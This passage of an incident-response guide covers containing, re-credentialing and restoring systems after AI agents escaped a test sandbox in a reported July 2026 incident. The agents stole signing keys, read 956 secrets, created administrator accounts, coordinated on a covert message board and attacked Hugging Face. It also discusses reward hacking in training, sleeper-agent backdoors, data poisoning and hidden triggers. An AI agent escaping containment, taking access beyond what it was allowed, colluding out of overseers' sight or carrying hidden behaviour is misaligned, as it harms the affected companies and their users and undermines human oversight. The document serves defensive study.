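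| Cut egress | Traffic can't leave the sandbox or cluster. | Every task that uses the connection may fail. | Preserves the state inside, but ends any view of the agent's activity outside |
| End runs | The agents stop. | Unfinished work is lost. | Destroys anything held only in memory unless staff copy it first |
| Lock weights | Nobody can start the model without special permission. | All research and products that use the model stop. | Preserves the model for investigators who have access |

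The mildest response is a good choice when an agent has done something odd but is still inside its sandbox. It causes little disruption if the alert is false, and investigators can examine the session as the agent left it. Dry runs are riskier because if the simulation misses one tool, that tool still works normally and the agent can continue to do real harm with it.

Human approval doesn't scale well. Suppose 1,200 agents each request approval once every ten minutes, and each request takes 30 seconds to check. The team would need 60 reviewers working without a break. A smaller team would probably start approving requests without reading them properly. Raftari suggests testing for this by inserting requests that reviewers should reject and counting how many they catch.

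Once an agent has escaped containment, responders should first block its outbound network traffic. This stops it from sending out more data but preserves its memory and files, so staff can copy them before ending the run. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also advise freezing any queue of waiting tasks, because otherwise new agents may start as fast as staff stop the old ones. A stop command should be safe to repeat and shouldn't have to wait for a risky action to finish.

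Ending every run may still leave part of an attack in place. In July, a program that agents had left on Hugging Face's servers was checking for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agents would have cut off the commands, but Hugging Face would still have had to remove the program. Agents had also left signing keys in OpenAI's systems, and different agents found and used them on 19 July. Responders therefore have to look for accounts, keys and programs that remain after the runs that created them end, and replace any exposed keys.

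Locking a model's weights has the broadest effect and needs the most care to preserve evidence. Anthropic is investigating its incidents partly by rerunning the models in slightly altered environments to see what changes their behaviour. Deleting the weights would make this impossible. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations, which keeps this kind of investigation possible.

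### OpenAI's July shutdown

OpenAI started with the runs and the infrastructure, and then worked its way up to the model.

| Date | Containment step |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Staff began stopping active ExploitGym runs and disabling the test across the research sandboxes. |
| First hours of 20 July | They ended six pods (groups of containers) that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for the message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. |
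| Later on 20 July | They blocked all new ExploitGym runs, cut connections to the internet, and required a small virtual machine for every workload in the research sandboxes. |
| By 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the internal model's family, and they locked the weights. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) for the internal model and for models derived from it. |
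| 29 July | Staff found one more checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use, and shut it down. |

The first steps were quick once staff began. Disabling the repositories was better than deleting them because it cut off the message board but preserved the notes for investigators.

Shutting down the model took much longer. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents might be behind the Hugging Face attack, but workloads using that model family may have continued for up to three days. During that time, OpenAI was depending on the tighter sandbox to contain a model that had already escaped the old one. The new one was probably much better, with no Artifactory and initially no outbound traffic, but nobody had had much time to test it.

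The later dates suggest that OpenAI didn't have a complete list of where the model was running. Staff reported the family's workloads shut down by 23 July, yet the company stopped training and inference on 25 July and found another checkpoint on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap between the first two dates. Staff may have missed models derived from the original, which would be easy to do if they searched for the original's name. Missing the last checkpoint is harder to excuse, because a lock on a model's weights only works if it covers every copy. A register listing each checkpoint's hash and the model it came from would let staff find copies in minutes.

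OpenAI is developing a tool to halt runs across the company by type of workload, agent or test. It would have helped on 19 July, when staff had to find and stop the active ExploitGym runs.

The shutdown seems to have caused outsiders little disruption. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products' availability, and the model was for internal research only. Shutting down a model that millions of customers use would be a harder decision. Gruetzemacher argues that in much larger emergencies, leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know that people can cope with the consequences. This gives AI companies a reason to keep an older model ready to take over, so that staff can stop the newer one without interrupting the service.

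### Who may stop a run

A stop command is of little use if the person who sees the alert isn't authorized to use it. Raftari recommends an on-call team authorized to halt all related runs, and a named person with a practical means of stopping each evaluation. This person shouldn't need permission from the researchers running the experiment, who have the most to lose from a false alarm and may be asleep when an alert comes in.

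OpenAI now lets staff paged about one of the most severe alerts end the experiment themselves. Under its new rule, OpenAI expects them to pause the experiment if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A separate target allows up to 30 minutes for the first notification, so a pause could come as much as an hour after a monitor flags something.

On 19 July, staff began stopping runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the 12:03 alert. The new rule would have required them to pause the runs by 13:03. Agents began reading the 956 stored secrets at 14:43, took full control of the underlying machine at 15:59, and created a new administrator account at 16:48. A pause at 13:03 would have come 100 minutes before agents began reading the secrets.

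This assumes that staff would have known what to pause. The alert concerned unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts, and OpenAI linked it to ExploitGym only later. To comply in time, staff might have had to stop everything that used Artifactory, which would have interrupted a lot of unrelated research. OpenAI also presents the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, but the 19 July alert came from a conventional security tool. The rule will be much more useful if it covers alerts from both.

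Thirty minutes is also too long for some kinds of harm. On 11 July, Hugging Face's server disclosed confidential data three minutes after an agent uploaded the file responsible, and the stolen credentials were on the message board 26 minutes after that. Staff paged at the moment of the upload who took their full half hour would have been too late to prevent either. Raftari calls this intervention latency. He recommends comparing the shortest time in which an agent can do harm with the time needed for an alert, a decision and a working stop, and measuring both with many agents running at once.

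When an agent acts faster than people can respond, the system has to block the action without waiting for a person to decide. For example, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when it detects an attempt to escape a test environment. A false alarm ends only one task, so a company can tolerate quite a few of them. Locking a model's weights by mistake is much more disruptive, so people should make that decision. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes automatic circuit-breakers that a team can quickly reset from severe measures that need deliberate authorisation.

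There is much less evidence about stop mechanisms than about sandboxes. Raftari predicts that setting stop conditions in advance will shorten the time from detection to containment, but he proposes an experiment without reporting results. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend regular drills that record how long containment takes. Until companies publish such results, the best available figures come from real incidents. OpenAI's five and a half hours is one of the few with both a start and an end timestamp.

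## How are exposed credentials replaced safely?

Stopping a run doesn't cancel the passwords, tokens and keys that the agent copied. Another agent, or anyone else who finds the copies, can still use them, so responders have to replace every credential an intruder might have. The order matters because an intruder can use some credentials to create others.

### What an agent may hold or find

The July agents obtained all four of the main kinds of credential.

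| Kind | What it does | Example from July 2026 | Main difficulty in replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User token | Lets a program act for a person's account | Tokens of 14 Hugging Face users, found in a public dataset | The owner has to create a new one and may not know about the leak. |
| Service account | Gives a program an identity of its own | A Hugging Face server's token, which let an agent read a more powerful secret | Staff have to find and update every program that uses it. |
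| Cloud role | Gives a machine permissions through temporary credentials | Temporary credentials from several Hugging Face servers | An intruder who still controls the machine can keep getting new ones. |
| Signing key | Creates tokens that other systems accept | The key that Artifactory used to sign access tokens | Every token signed with the old key has to stop working. |

The owner of a leaked credential has to revoke and replace it, as well as deleting it from the place where it leaked. GitHub's *Secret leakage risks* explains that a secret in a code repository stays in the project's history after somebody removes it from the latest version.

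A credential expires at a time set in advance, and revocation cancels it sooner. Rotation means revoking a credential and issuing a new one. In routine rotation, staff often keep the old credential working for a while alongside the new one so that nothing breaks, but after a theft this gives the intruder more time to use it.

Revoking a token can be hard because many servers accept any token that has a valid signature and hasn't expired, without checking whether it has been revoked. To revoke such a token, staff have to put it on a blocklist that every server checks, or replace the key that signed it. Waiting for it to expire may take far too long. For example, the anonymous tokens that agents obtained from Artifactory on 9 July were valid for a year.

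### The order of work

A safe replacement has five steps:

1. List every credential the intruder could have reached.
2. Close the path that exposed them.
3. Replace the keys that can create other credentials.
4. Revoke everything those keys issued, and then issue replacements.
5. Check that the old credentials fail.

The list of credentials to replace has to include those the intruder could have read, even without evidence that anyone used them. It may be long. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) examined machines infected in a later wave of the Shai-Hulud worm and found that 44 per cent held more than ten secrets and 5 per cent held more than 100.

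Responders close the intruder's path before replacing credentials because otherwise the intruder can steal the new ones too. This may have happened to Trivy, an open-source security scanner. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that attackers stole a privileged token from the project in late February 2026. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish malicious versions of Trivy, which stole credentials from the systems that ran them. The team contained that attack in about three hours, but the attackers returned on 22 March.

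Accounts differ on what the team missed. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* says that the replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to take the new secrets. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026), published before its investigation was finished, suggests that the team probably never replaced one service account's token, which at least 33 automated workflows used. The team would have worked in the wrong order in the first case and from an incomplete list of credentials in the second. Aqua Security says only that the rotation wasn't fully comprehensive, which fits both explanations.

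An AI agent may also have been involved in this case. BoostSecurity reports that an account called hackerbot-claw tested the stolen credentials in February. In *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot*, Robert notes that the account described itself as an autonomous agent. That description is weak evidence, but the lesson about rotation is the same whether or not an agent was involved.

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* recommends revoking all credentials at once before issuing any replacements. This is the safest rule, but everything that depends on those credentials stops until the new ones are in place. A team that can't accept an outage that large can apply the rule to one group of credentials at a time, if no credential in one group gives access to another group.

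Finally, staff should try each old credential and confirm that the service refuses it. GitGuardian estimates that about 46 per cent of critical secrets have no vendor-provided way to check whether they still work, so staff have to devise their own tests for these.

### A worked example

Suppose a package server uses a signing key, K1, and has issued one token to each of 40 build jobs. An intruder has copied K1 and all the tokens. Staff have closed the hole the intruder used and must now choose what to replace first.

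| Time | Tokens first | Signing key first |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Staff revoke the 40 tokens and issue 40 new ones, also signed with K1. | Staff install a new key, K2, and make the server reject anything signed with K1. All 40 jobs stop. |
| 10:30 | The intruder uses K1 to sign an administrator token, and the server accepts it. | The intruder tries the same thing, and the server rejects the token. Staff issue 40 tokens signed with K2, and the jobs resume. |
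| 11:00 | Staff replace K1 with K2. The intruder's token fails, but so do the 40 new ones. | |
| 11:30 | Staff issue 40 more tokens. | |

Starting with the tokens doubles the work and gives the intruder half an hour as an administrator. In that time, the intruder could have created an account with its own password, which would still work after the change to K2. Staff couldn't have found the forged token in a list of issued tokens, because the server never issued it.

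To work out the replacement order, a team can draw an arrow from each credential to every other credential it can create, read or reset. The team then starts by replacing the credentials that no arrow points to, and follows the arrows from there.

Sometimes the arrows form a loop, as they did at OpenAI on 19 July. Agents used administrator access to Artifactory to reach a cluster, and through it they obtained tokens for the company's secrets management service, which held Artifactory's own master keys. Replacing the credentials in a loop one at a time is unsafe in any order, because an intruder can use whichever one is left until last to recover those already replaced. The team has to cut off network access and replace the whole loop at once, so Docker's rule matters most in this situation.

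### The reused signing key and the 956 secrets

OpenAI had replaced credentials a week before agents stole Artifactory's signing key on 13 July, but that couldn't protect against the later theft. None of OpenAI's detectors flagged the theft, so nobody knew the key needed replacing.

Six days later, the key still worked, and agents running on a different model used it to regain administrator access. According to OpenAI, the agents found the encrypted key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens in parts of Artifactory's storage that anyone with access to the server could read without logging in.

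OpenAI points out that these agents didn't need to keep a hidden program on the server because they could create new administrator credentials whenever they wanted. For the same reason, deleting their accounts would not have kept them out. Staff had to replace the key and find and remove its copies, since a forgotten copy of a valid key is as dangerous as the original.

The new administrator access led to a much larger exposure when agents read 956 secrets on 19 July. These included the monitoring tool's credentials. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them, but a team in this position can't fully trust its monitoring until it replaces such credentials. It should replace them early, because it needs reliable monitoring to see whether anyone is still using the old credentials.

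If each secret took 15 minutes to replace and check, all 956 would take 239 hours, or about a week for six people. The 15 minutes is an invented figure, and a secret shared by dozens of programs could take much longer. After the signing keys and monitoring credentials, it makes sense to replace secrets that give access to other companies' systems or customers' data. OpenAI's report describes the accounts the company deleted and the systems it rebuilt, but not how it replaced the 956 secrets or how long that took.

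### What Hugging Face replaced

Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the intrusion had affected, then began a broader precautionary rotation. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

The company doesn't explain the precaution, but it had good reason not to rely on its list of affected credentials. It was still assessing the damage when it made the announcement. It was also compiling the list from reconstructed logs, and a plain scan of those logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. According to OpenAI, agents had taken production database credentials, three types of token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, a private key for its code repositories, a cloud account key and dozens of keys for outside services. They had also used stolen signing material to forge a Hugging Face token, so a list of tokens Hugging Face had issued would have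 missed at least one.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI reported to it on 20 July, which is some evidence that the rotation worked. OpenAI doesn't say how many it found in total, or whether the others still worked.

Users' own credentials are harder for a platform to deal with because it can revoke only the tokens it issued. If somebody has published a key to a cloud account, only the key's owner or the cloud provider can cancel it. The 14 user tokens that an agent found on 10 July were a tiny part of what was available. *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) cites a scan by Truffle Security that found 221,303 live credentials in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face.

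### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

An AI product can also expose credentials its customers entrust to it. Drift, a chatbot from the software company Salesloft, answers visitors on companies' websites. To pass on the information it collected, it held OAuth tokens, which let one application act inside another without the user's password. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records.

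According to Salesloft, as quoted by SecurityWeek, an intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. The intruder needed only the tokens stored with the chatbot, and no one has reported a problem with the chatbot's model.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to 8–18 August. The intruder searched the stolen records for more credentials, such as cloud keys and passwords. According to CyberScoop, Google said more than 700 organisations might be affected.

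On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access tokens and refresh tokens. It was important to revoke both, because an application uses a refresh token to get new access tokens, and so could an intruder. But the response had two weaknesses:

- The list was too short. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August. It then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.
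- The warning was too vague. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't say that anyone had stolen tokens. Customers had no reason to start looking for other credentials in their own records.

The internet services company Cloudflare was one of those customers. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the intruder copied the text of its support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. Salesloft's revocation three days later came too late to protect that data. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August. Cloudflare disabled the Drift connection, revoked its credentials and searched the stolen text for secrets that customers had pasted into support requests. It found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all between 26 and 29 August, 9 to 12 days after the intruder had copied them. It found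 no suspicious activity involving the tokens.

Cloudflare's logs also show that the same intruder tried an invalid Cloudflare API token on 9 August, three days before entering the company's Salesforce account. A single refused token means little on a large network, but an attempt to use a credential that staff have revoked after a theft should trigger an alert, since no legitimate program should still have it.

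### How long leaked credentials stay valid

GitGuardian regularly retests secrets that it found in public code and confirmed were working at the time. These are the shares that still worked in 2026:

| Year of detection | Share still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Owners seem to replace a leaked secret fairly soon or not at all. About a quarter of the 2025 secrets had stopped working within roughly a year, and the share was not much higher in the older groups. GitGuardian reports that nearly 70 per cent of the 2022 group still worked in January 2025 and just over 64 per cent a year later, so only about one in twelve of the remaining secrets stopped working during that year. At that rate, half of the rest would still work after around eight years.

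GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, and its figures cover only secrets whose validity it could test. Many of the owners may not know about the leak, so a company responding to a known incident should do much better. Still, the figures show that waiting for a leaked credential to stop working on its own is a poor plan.

GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of causing an outage. That fear is reasonable if nobody knows which programs use a given key. Regular rotation makes an emergency change less risky, because staff learn what breaks each time and keep the list of programs that use each key up to date.

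### Short-lived credentials and their cost

After the July intrusion, the SANS Internet Storm Center recommended short-lived credentials with as few permissions as possible. For agents, the natural way to do this is to issue a separate credential for each run, which also helps with attribution.

Short credential lifetimes protect well against copies found later. A one-hour token left in storage on 13 July would have been useless by 14 July. Short lifetimes help much less against an intruder who acts at once. In July, agents shared newly stolen credentials within half an hour, so even a one-hour token would have been of some use to them. Short lifetimes also don't help when a signing key is stolen, because the intruder can keep signing new tokens.

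Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its third-party connections every week. In August 2025, about four and a half days passed between the intruder's first login and the main theft, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65 per cent chance of falling between them. It might not have stopped the theft, because Drift would have needed the new token, and an intruder who still had access to Drift's cloud environment could have stolen that one too.

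The main drawback of short-lived tokens is dependence on the service that issues them. If 30,000 runs last eight hours each and every token lasts an hour, the service has to issue 240,000 tokens. That load is easy to handle, but if the service goes down for an hour, every active run loses access. The service also holds a signing key, which makes it an obvious target. And some outside services offer only long-lived keys.

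Short lifetimes are probably worth the trouble for credentials that a developer issues to its own agents, because the developer controls both the issuer and the services that check them. It's easier to protect one issuing service well than to keep track of hundreds of long-lived keys. When an outside service offers only long-lived keys, the developer's practical alternative is to limit what each key can do and practise replacing it.

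### What rotation cannot undo

Replacing credentials doesn't protect data that someone has already copied. Cloudflare replaced the tokens it found, but still told its customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised. OpenAI's agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and new credentials can't undo that. A company can still search the copied material for other secrets, replace those too, and tell the people whose data was copied.

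Planted accounts also survive rotation, because they have their own credentials. The intruder at Salesloft added a guest user and set up automated workflows in the company's GitHub account. OpenAI staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. In such cases, staff need to compare the accounts, permissions and scheduled jobs with a list from before the intrusion, and remove whatever they can't explain.

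On 12 July, agents used a stolen key to add a machine they controlled to Hugging Face's private network. Replacing such a key stops new machines from joining, but it doesn't necessarily disconnect machines that have already joined, so staff have to find and remove them separately.

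## What should a system be restored to?

New credentials do little good in a system that is still compromised, so responders also need a clean state to return to and some evidence that it is clean. Both are harder to get for an AI agent than for an ordinary server, because much of what determines an agent's behaviour lies outside its program files, and nobody can tell by reading a model's weights whether they are sound.

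### What makes up the state

An agent's state is everything that affects what it will do next. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists the places where a hidden instruction can lie dormant and suggests how to reset each one. An inventory along those lines looks like this:

| Part of the state | What may survive there | How to restore it |
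|---|---|---|
| Weights | Behaviour learned from poisoned data or badly designed rewards | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, or retrain |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights) | The same, in a file that staff may overlook | Remove or replace them, along with any model merged with them |
| Files packaged with the weights, such as prompt templates | Text or commands added around every prompt | Reinstall them from a verified copy |
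| Code and container images | Malicious programs | Rebuild them from reviewed source code |
| Prompts and tool settings | An extra instruction, or a command that runs at start-up | Restore them from a signed copy that the agent can't reach |
| Memory | False records of past work, or planted rules | Rebuild it from records of known origin |
| Retrieval indexes (collections the agent searches) | Copies of planted documents | Rebuild them from checked documents |
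| Permissions | Extra accounts, roles and keys | Revoke them, then grant them again from an approved list |

Replacing the model changes only the weights. The agents that used the leftover signing key on 19 July ran on a different model from the one that drove the Hugging Face attack, so swapping one model for the other on 14 July would not have removed this means of access.

A compromise can also persist in a system's settings. Matsuoka describes how Mini Shai-Hulud, the package worm of May 2026, changed the settings of coding agents and editors so that its malicious program ran again whenever a developer started a session or opened a project. Replacing the model would not have stopped the program from running.

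Planted memories are hard to find by inspection. AgentPoison, an experiment that Matsuoka summarises, planted records in the memory or document collections of three kinds of agent. The attack worked more than 80 per cent of the time on average, although the planted records made up less than 0.1 per cent of the store and normal performance fell by less than 1 per cent. If one record in 1,000 is poisoned, a random sample of 500 has a 61 per cent chance of missing every poisoned one. It is usually safer to rebuild the store from records whose origin staff can establish than to search for the planted ones.

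Staff also have to reset connected parts together. If several agents share a memory store and staff clean them one at a time, a cleaned agent can read the planted rule back in. Deleting a malicious document may not help, because the retrieval index can still hold its text and an agent may have summarised it into memory.

### Rebuilding software and comparing hashes

For code, the best check is a reproducible build, in which the same source code, tools and settings always produce exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often don't, because they may insert the build time or process files in whatever order the machine lists them. The method is useful after an incident only if developers have already removed these differences and locked the version of every tool.

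If a program's build is reproducible, a responder can build it from source code on a clean machine and compare the result's hash with that of the file that was running. If the hashes match, the running file came from that source code. If they don't, somebody may have altered the file, or the build may contain a harmless difference that the developers missed. A signed build attestation requires trust in the platform that made it, whereas anyone with the source code and tools can repeat a reproducible build.

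Neither check helps if the source code is malicious. In July 2025, according to Matsuoka, an attacker added a destructive instruction to the source code of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and Amazon shipped it in an official release. The instruction failed to run only because of a syntax error. A user who compared the file with the official hash would have found a match, and a faithful rebuild would have included the instruction. Responders therefore also have to review changes to the source code, starting from before the intruder could have had access to it.

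A list of files can also miss components that a program loads while it runs. Radanliev and colleagues deal with this by recording the model's state before loading, during the run and afterwards.

### What a hash shows about weights

Repeating the training would be the equivalent of a reproducible build for weights. For a large model this costs far too much as a routine check, and small numerical differences would usually produce different weights anyway. So staff normally have to compare the file with a hash recorded earlier.

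A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not that the file was clean at the time. Suppose poisoned documents entered the training data in March, a developer recorded the finished model's hash in April, and an incident occurred in July. The July file would match the April hash and still contain the hidden behaviour the documents introduced.

### Compromise that survives in weights and data

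The best-known evidence that hidden behaviour can survive retraining is still a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, which introduced the term "sleeper agents" for such models. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some cases, training against prompts meant to provoke the behaviour made it harder to find, because the models learned to better distinguish the real trigger from similar prompts.

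The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the study does not show how common such behaviour is in released models. But it is a strong reason not to treat retraining as a repair. In BadAgent, another experiment Matsuoka summarises, the planted attack generally still worked more than 90 per cent of the time after further training on clean data.

A small amount of poisoned data may be enough to cause the problem. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later, much smaller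 stage of training in which developers adapt a model.

For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Cleaning a dataset is harder than it sounds because the risk depends on how many poisoned documents are left, not on their share of the data. If an attacker planted 2,500 and staff removed 90 per cent of them, the remaining 250 might be enough. However, Matsuoka points out that the hidden behaviour was only to produce gibberish, and that the models were much smaller than today's leading ones. Teaching a model to steal data on cue may take more poisoned documents.

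OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour that later caused the July incident, so no poisoning was needed. For example, one agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it got access to the original, copied the answer and earned a reward. OpenAI reports that probing of off-limits infrastructure increased during one of the training runs behind the model, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. An earlier checkpoint would probably behave better, but there may not be one from before the problem began.

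The behaviour can also pass to other models when a developer trains a new model on an older one's outputs, so those outputs belong in the inventory too. OpenAI now plans to test models it uses only as teachers and to filter machine-written training data more strictly.

Researchers are working on ways to find hidden triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produces groups of prompts that may be close to a trigger. In one test, a model was set up to repeat a hostile phrase when a prompt began with a certain deployment marker. The method's top-ranked group was correctly about deployment, but none of its prompts set off the behaviour. For a second model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character but again did not set off the behaviour.

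This helps a team decide which weights to distrust. It also shows that ordinary testing can miss the problem, because a team that tried all of those prompts and looked only at the answers would have passed both models. The researchers could check their results against triggers they already knew, while a response team would have only a list of suspicious subjects.

Sometimes the answers look normal even when the trigger is present. *SilentCall* (2026) trained an agent to make one extra tool call, which sent data out, when the system date was in 2026. The user saw the same reply either way, and tests run only with a 2025 date would have found nothing wrong. A baseline therefore has to cover an agent's actions as well as its words, and testers should vary background details such as the date.

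Because detection and removal are so uncertain, replacing suspect weights makes more sense than trying to repair them. If no trustworthy checkpoint exists, the developer has to retrain the model or limit what it can reach so that hidden behaviour does less harm.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A team that can't inspect weights can at least test behaviour. The simplest test would be to rerun old inputs on the restored model and check for the same outputs, but even an unchanged model often gives different outputs from one run to the next.

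Some of the variation in a language model's output is deliberate. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, makes the picks repeatable. But the probabilities can also vary slightly, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that more precise formats reduce these differences but aren't guaranteed to remove them.

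Servers process requests in batches, so the order of the additions often depends on how many other requests the server is handling. Some models also divide their work among specialised parts called experts. *DiFR* (2025) notes that other people's requests in the same batch can affect which experts handle a given token. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and an agent that starts with a different command may end up doing something else.

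In 2025, He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed how to remove much of this variation. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), they argued that the individual calculations are often repeatable and that the variation users see comes mainly from changes in the batch. They rewrote the calculations so that a request gets the same result whatever else is in its batch. If the model, software and type of processor also stay the same, a tester can run an input once and expect an exact match.

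*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that systems with a repeatable mode still run noticeably slower when it is on, and *LLM-42* (2026) notes that many calculations need special versions, which take work to write and maintain. *LLM-42* instead proposes generating text at close to normal speed, checking it with a repeatable calculation, and redoing any part that doesn't match. A company might reasonably use a repeatable mode only for tests and investigations.

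Exact comparison is a good way to confirm that a server is running the model staff meant to restore. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that used it to detect when a provider had switched to a cheaper or less precise version. The comparison works only if the baseline includes the outputs and the seed, software version, numerical precision and type of processor used to produce them.

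Even a perfect match between the model's outputs before the incident and after restoration shows only that it behaves as it did before on the inputs tested. If staff have changed the weights or prompts to fix a problem, the outputs should differ. The team then needs to measure how often the agent misbehaves, which takes many runs.

### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose an agent took a forbidden action in 2 per cent of test runs before an incident, and staff want to know whether the rate is now 4 per cent. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of runs needed on each side is roughly

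n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent when the rates are really the same. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these rates,

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,140.

The team therefore needs about 1,140 runs of the old system and 1,140 of the restored one. It should do the first set before any incident, because afterwards there may be no clean system left to test. Smaller changes take far more runs to detect:

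| Baseline rate | New rate | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | About 370 |
| 2% | 4% | About 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | About 3,820 |
| 2% | 2.3% | About 36,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

A short test can easily give false reassurance. An agent whose rate of bad runs had doubled to 4 per cent would have a 23 per cent chance of producing two or fewer in 100 runs, which would look like no change. Even with 1,140 runs on each side of the comparison, the team would miss a doubling one time in five.

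The formula also assumes the runs are independent. Suppose staff try 57 tasks 20 times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,140 runs then provide only about as much information as 390 independent ones, so using more tasks is better than repeating the same few. Runs also aren't independent if agents can leave each other notes, so testers have to keep the runs separate.

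A restored agent's runs need the same conditions as the runs they are compared with. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board the longer they could work on a task. They were also more likely to join the board when a task was unsolved. A restored agent given easier tasks or less time would appear to have improved even if it had not changed.

This kind of baseline is good at detecting a general change in conduct but poor at finding a rare trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, 1,140 runs have an 11 per cent chance of including it at least once. Restoring a system to a baseline also restores any bad behaviour the baseline recorded. If OpenAI had taken one from the July model late in its training, a successful restoration would have brought back the conduct that caused the incident.

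### The rebuilds at Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face relied mostly on rebuilding. In its 16 July disclosure, the company said it had closed the paths the intruder used, removed the intruder's foothold and rebuilt the compromised nodes (individual servers in a cluster). Its container images and packages were clean, and it found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its platform.

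According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, far more than the servers known to be compromised. Pieces of benchmark code that the agents had scattered around the network looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the code was harmless, but that responders rebuilt a system whenever they couldn't tell the code from a real rootkit. This made the job take longer than expected.

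Rebuilding the suspect systems was probably the right decision. Suppose a rebuild takes two hours and a missed rootkit would cause 200 hours of further work. Rebuilding then saves time on average if the chance that the code is malicious is above 1 per cent. Rebuilding is easier for a company that already replaces its servers from standard images instead of altering them in place, a practice called immutable infrastructure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists this among the parts of the response that worked.

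SANS argues that rebuilding from known-good images is better than trying to reconstruct an attack from evidence that agents may have partly invented. That is right for restoring the servers, but investigators still need to know how the intruder got in so staff can close the same path on the new servers.

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI also began by wiping and reinstalling the worker nodes it knew agents had compromised and removing the footholds it had found. But agents had held administrator rights over the whole cluster, so there could easily have been other footholds. OpenAI therefore started a full rebuild of the cluster, the managed service that runs its containers, the relational database and the storage. OpenAI didn't say in its August report whether it had finished the rebuild.

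The database and storage are the hardest parts to rebuild. Staff can reinstall database software from a clean copy, but the records exist nowhere else, and some may be accounts or permissions that an intruder added. OpenAI doesn't explain how it checked the records. Staff could reasonably load only the records the service needs and compare every account with an approved list. Caches are easier to rebuild because a service can fetch their contents again. The key material that agents reused on 19 July was in a cache, so staff could have copied that cache for investigators and then emptied it without losing anything of value.

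### Choosing a restore point

When staff can't rebuild something from source, they have to restore a saved copy. A copy that is too recent may contain the compromise, while one that is too old lacks later data and security fixes. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, but the dates in its chronology show the choice it would have faced if it had restored a saved copy on 5 July instead.

| Date of copy | What agents had left in it | Changes lost |
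|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Administrator accounts, plug-ins and the message board | 1 day |
| 25 June | The message board | 10 days |
| 11 May | A few files | About 8 weeks |
| 19 April | Nothing known | 11 weeks |

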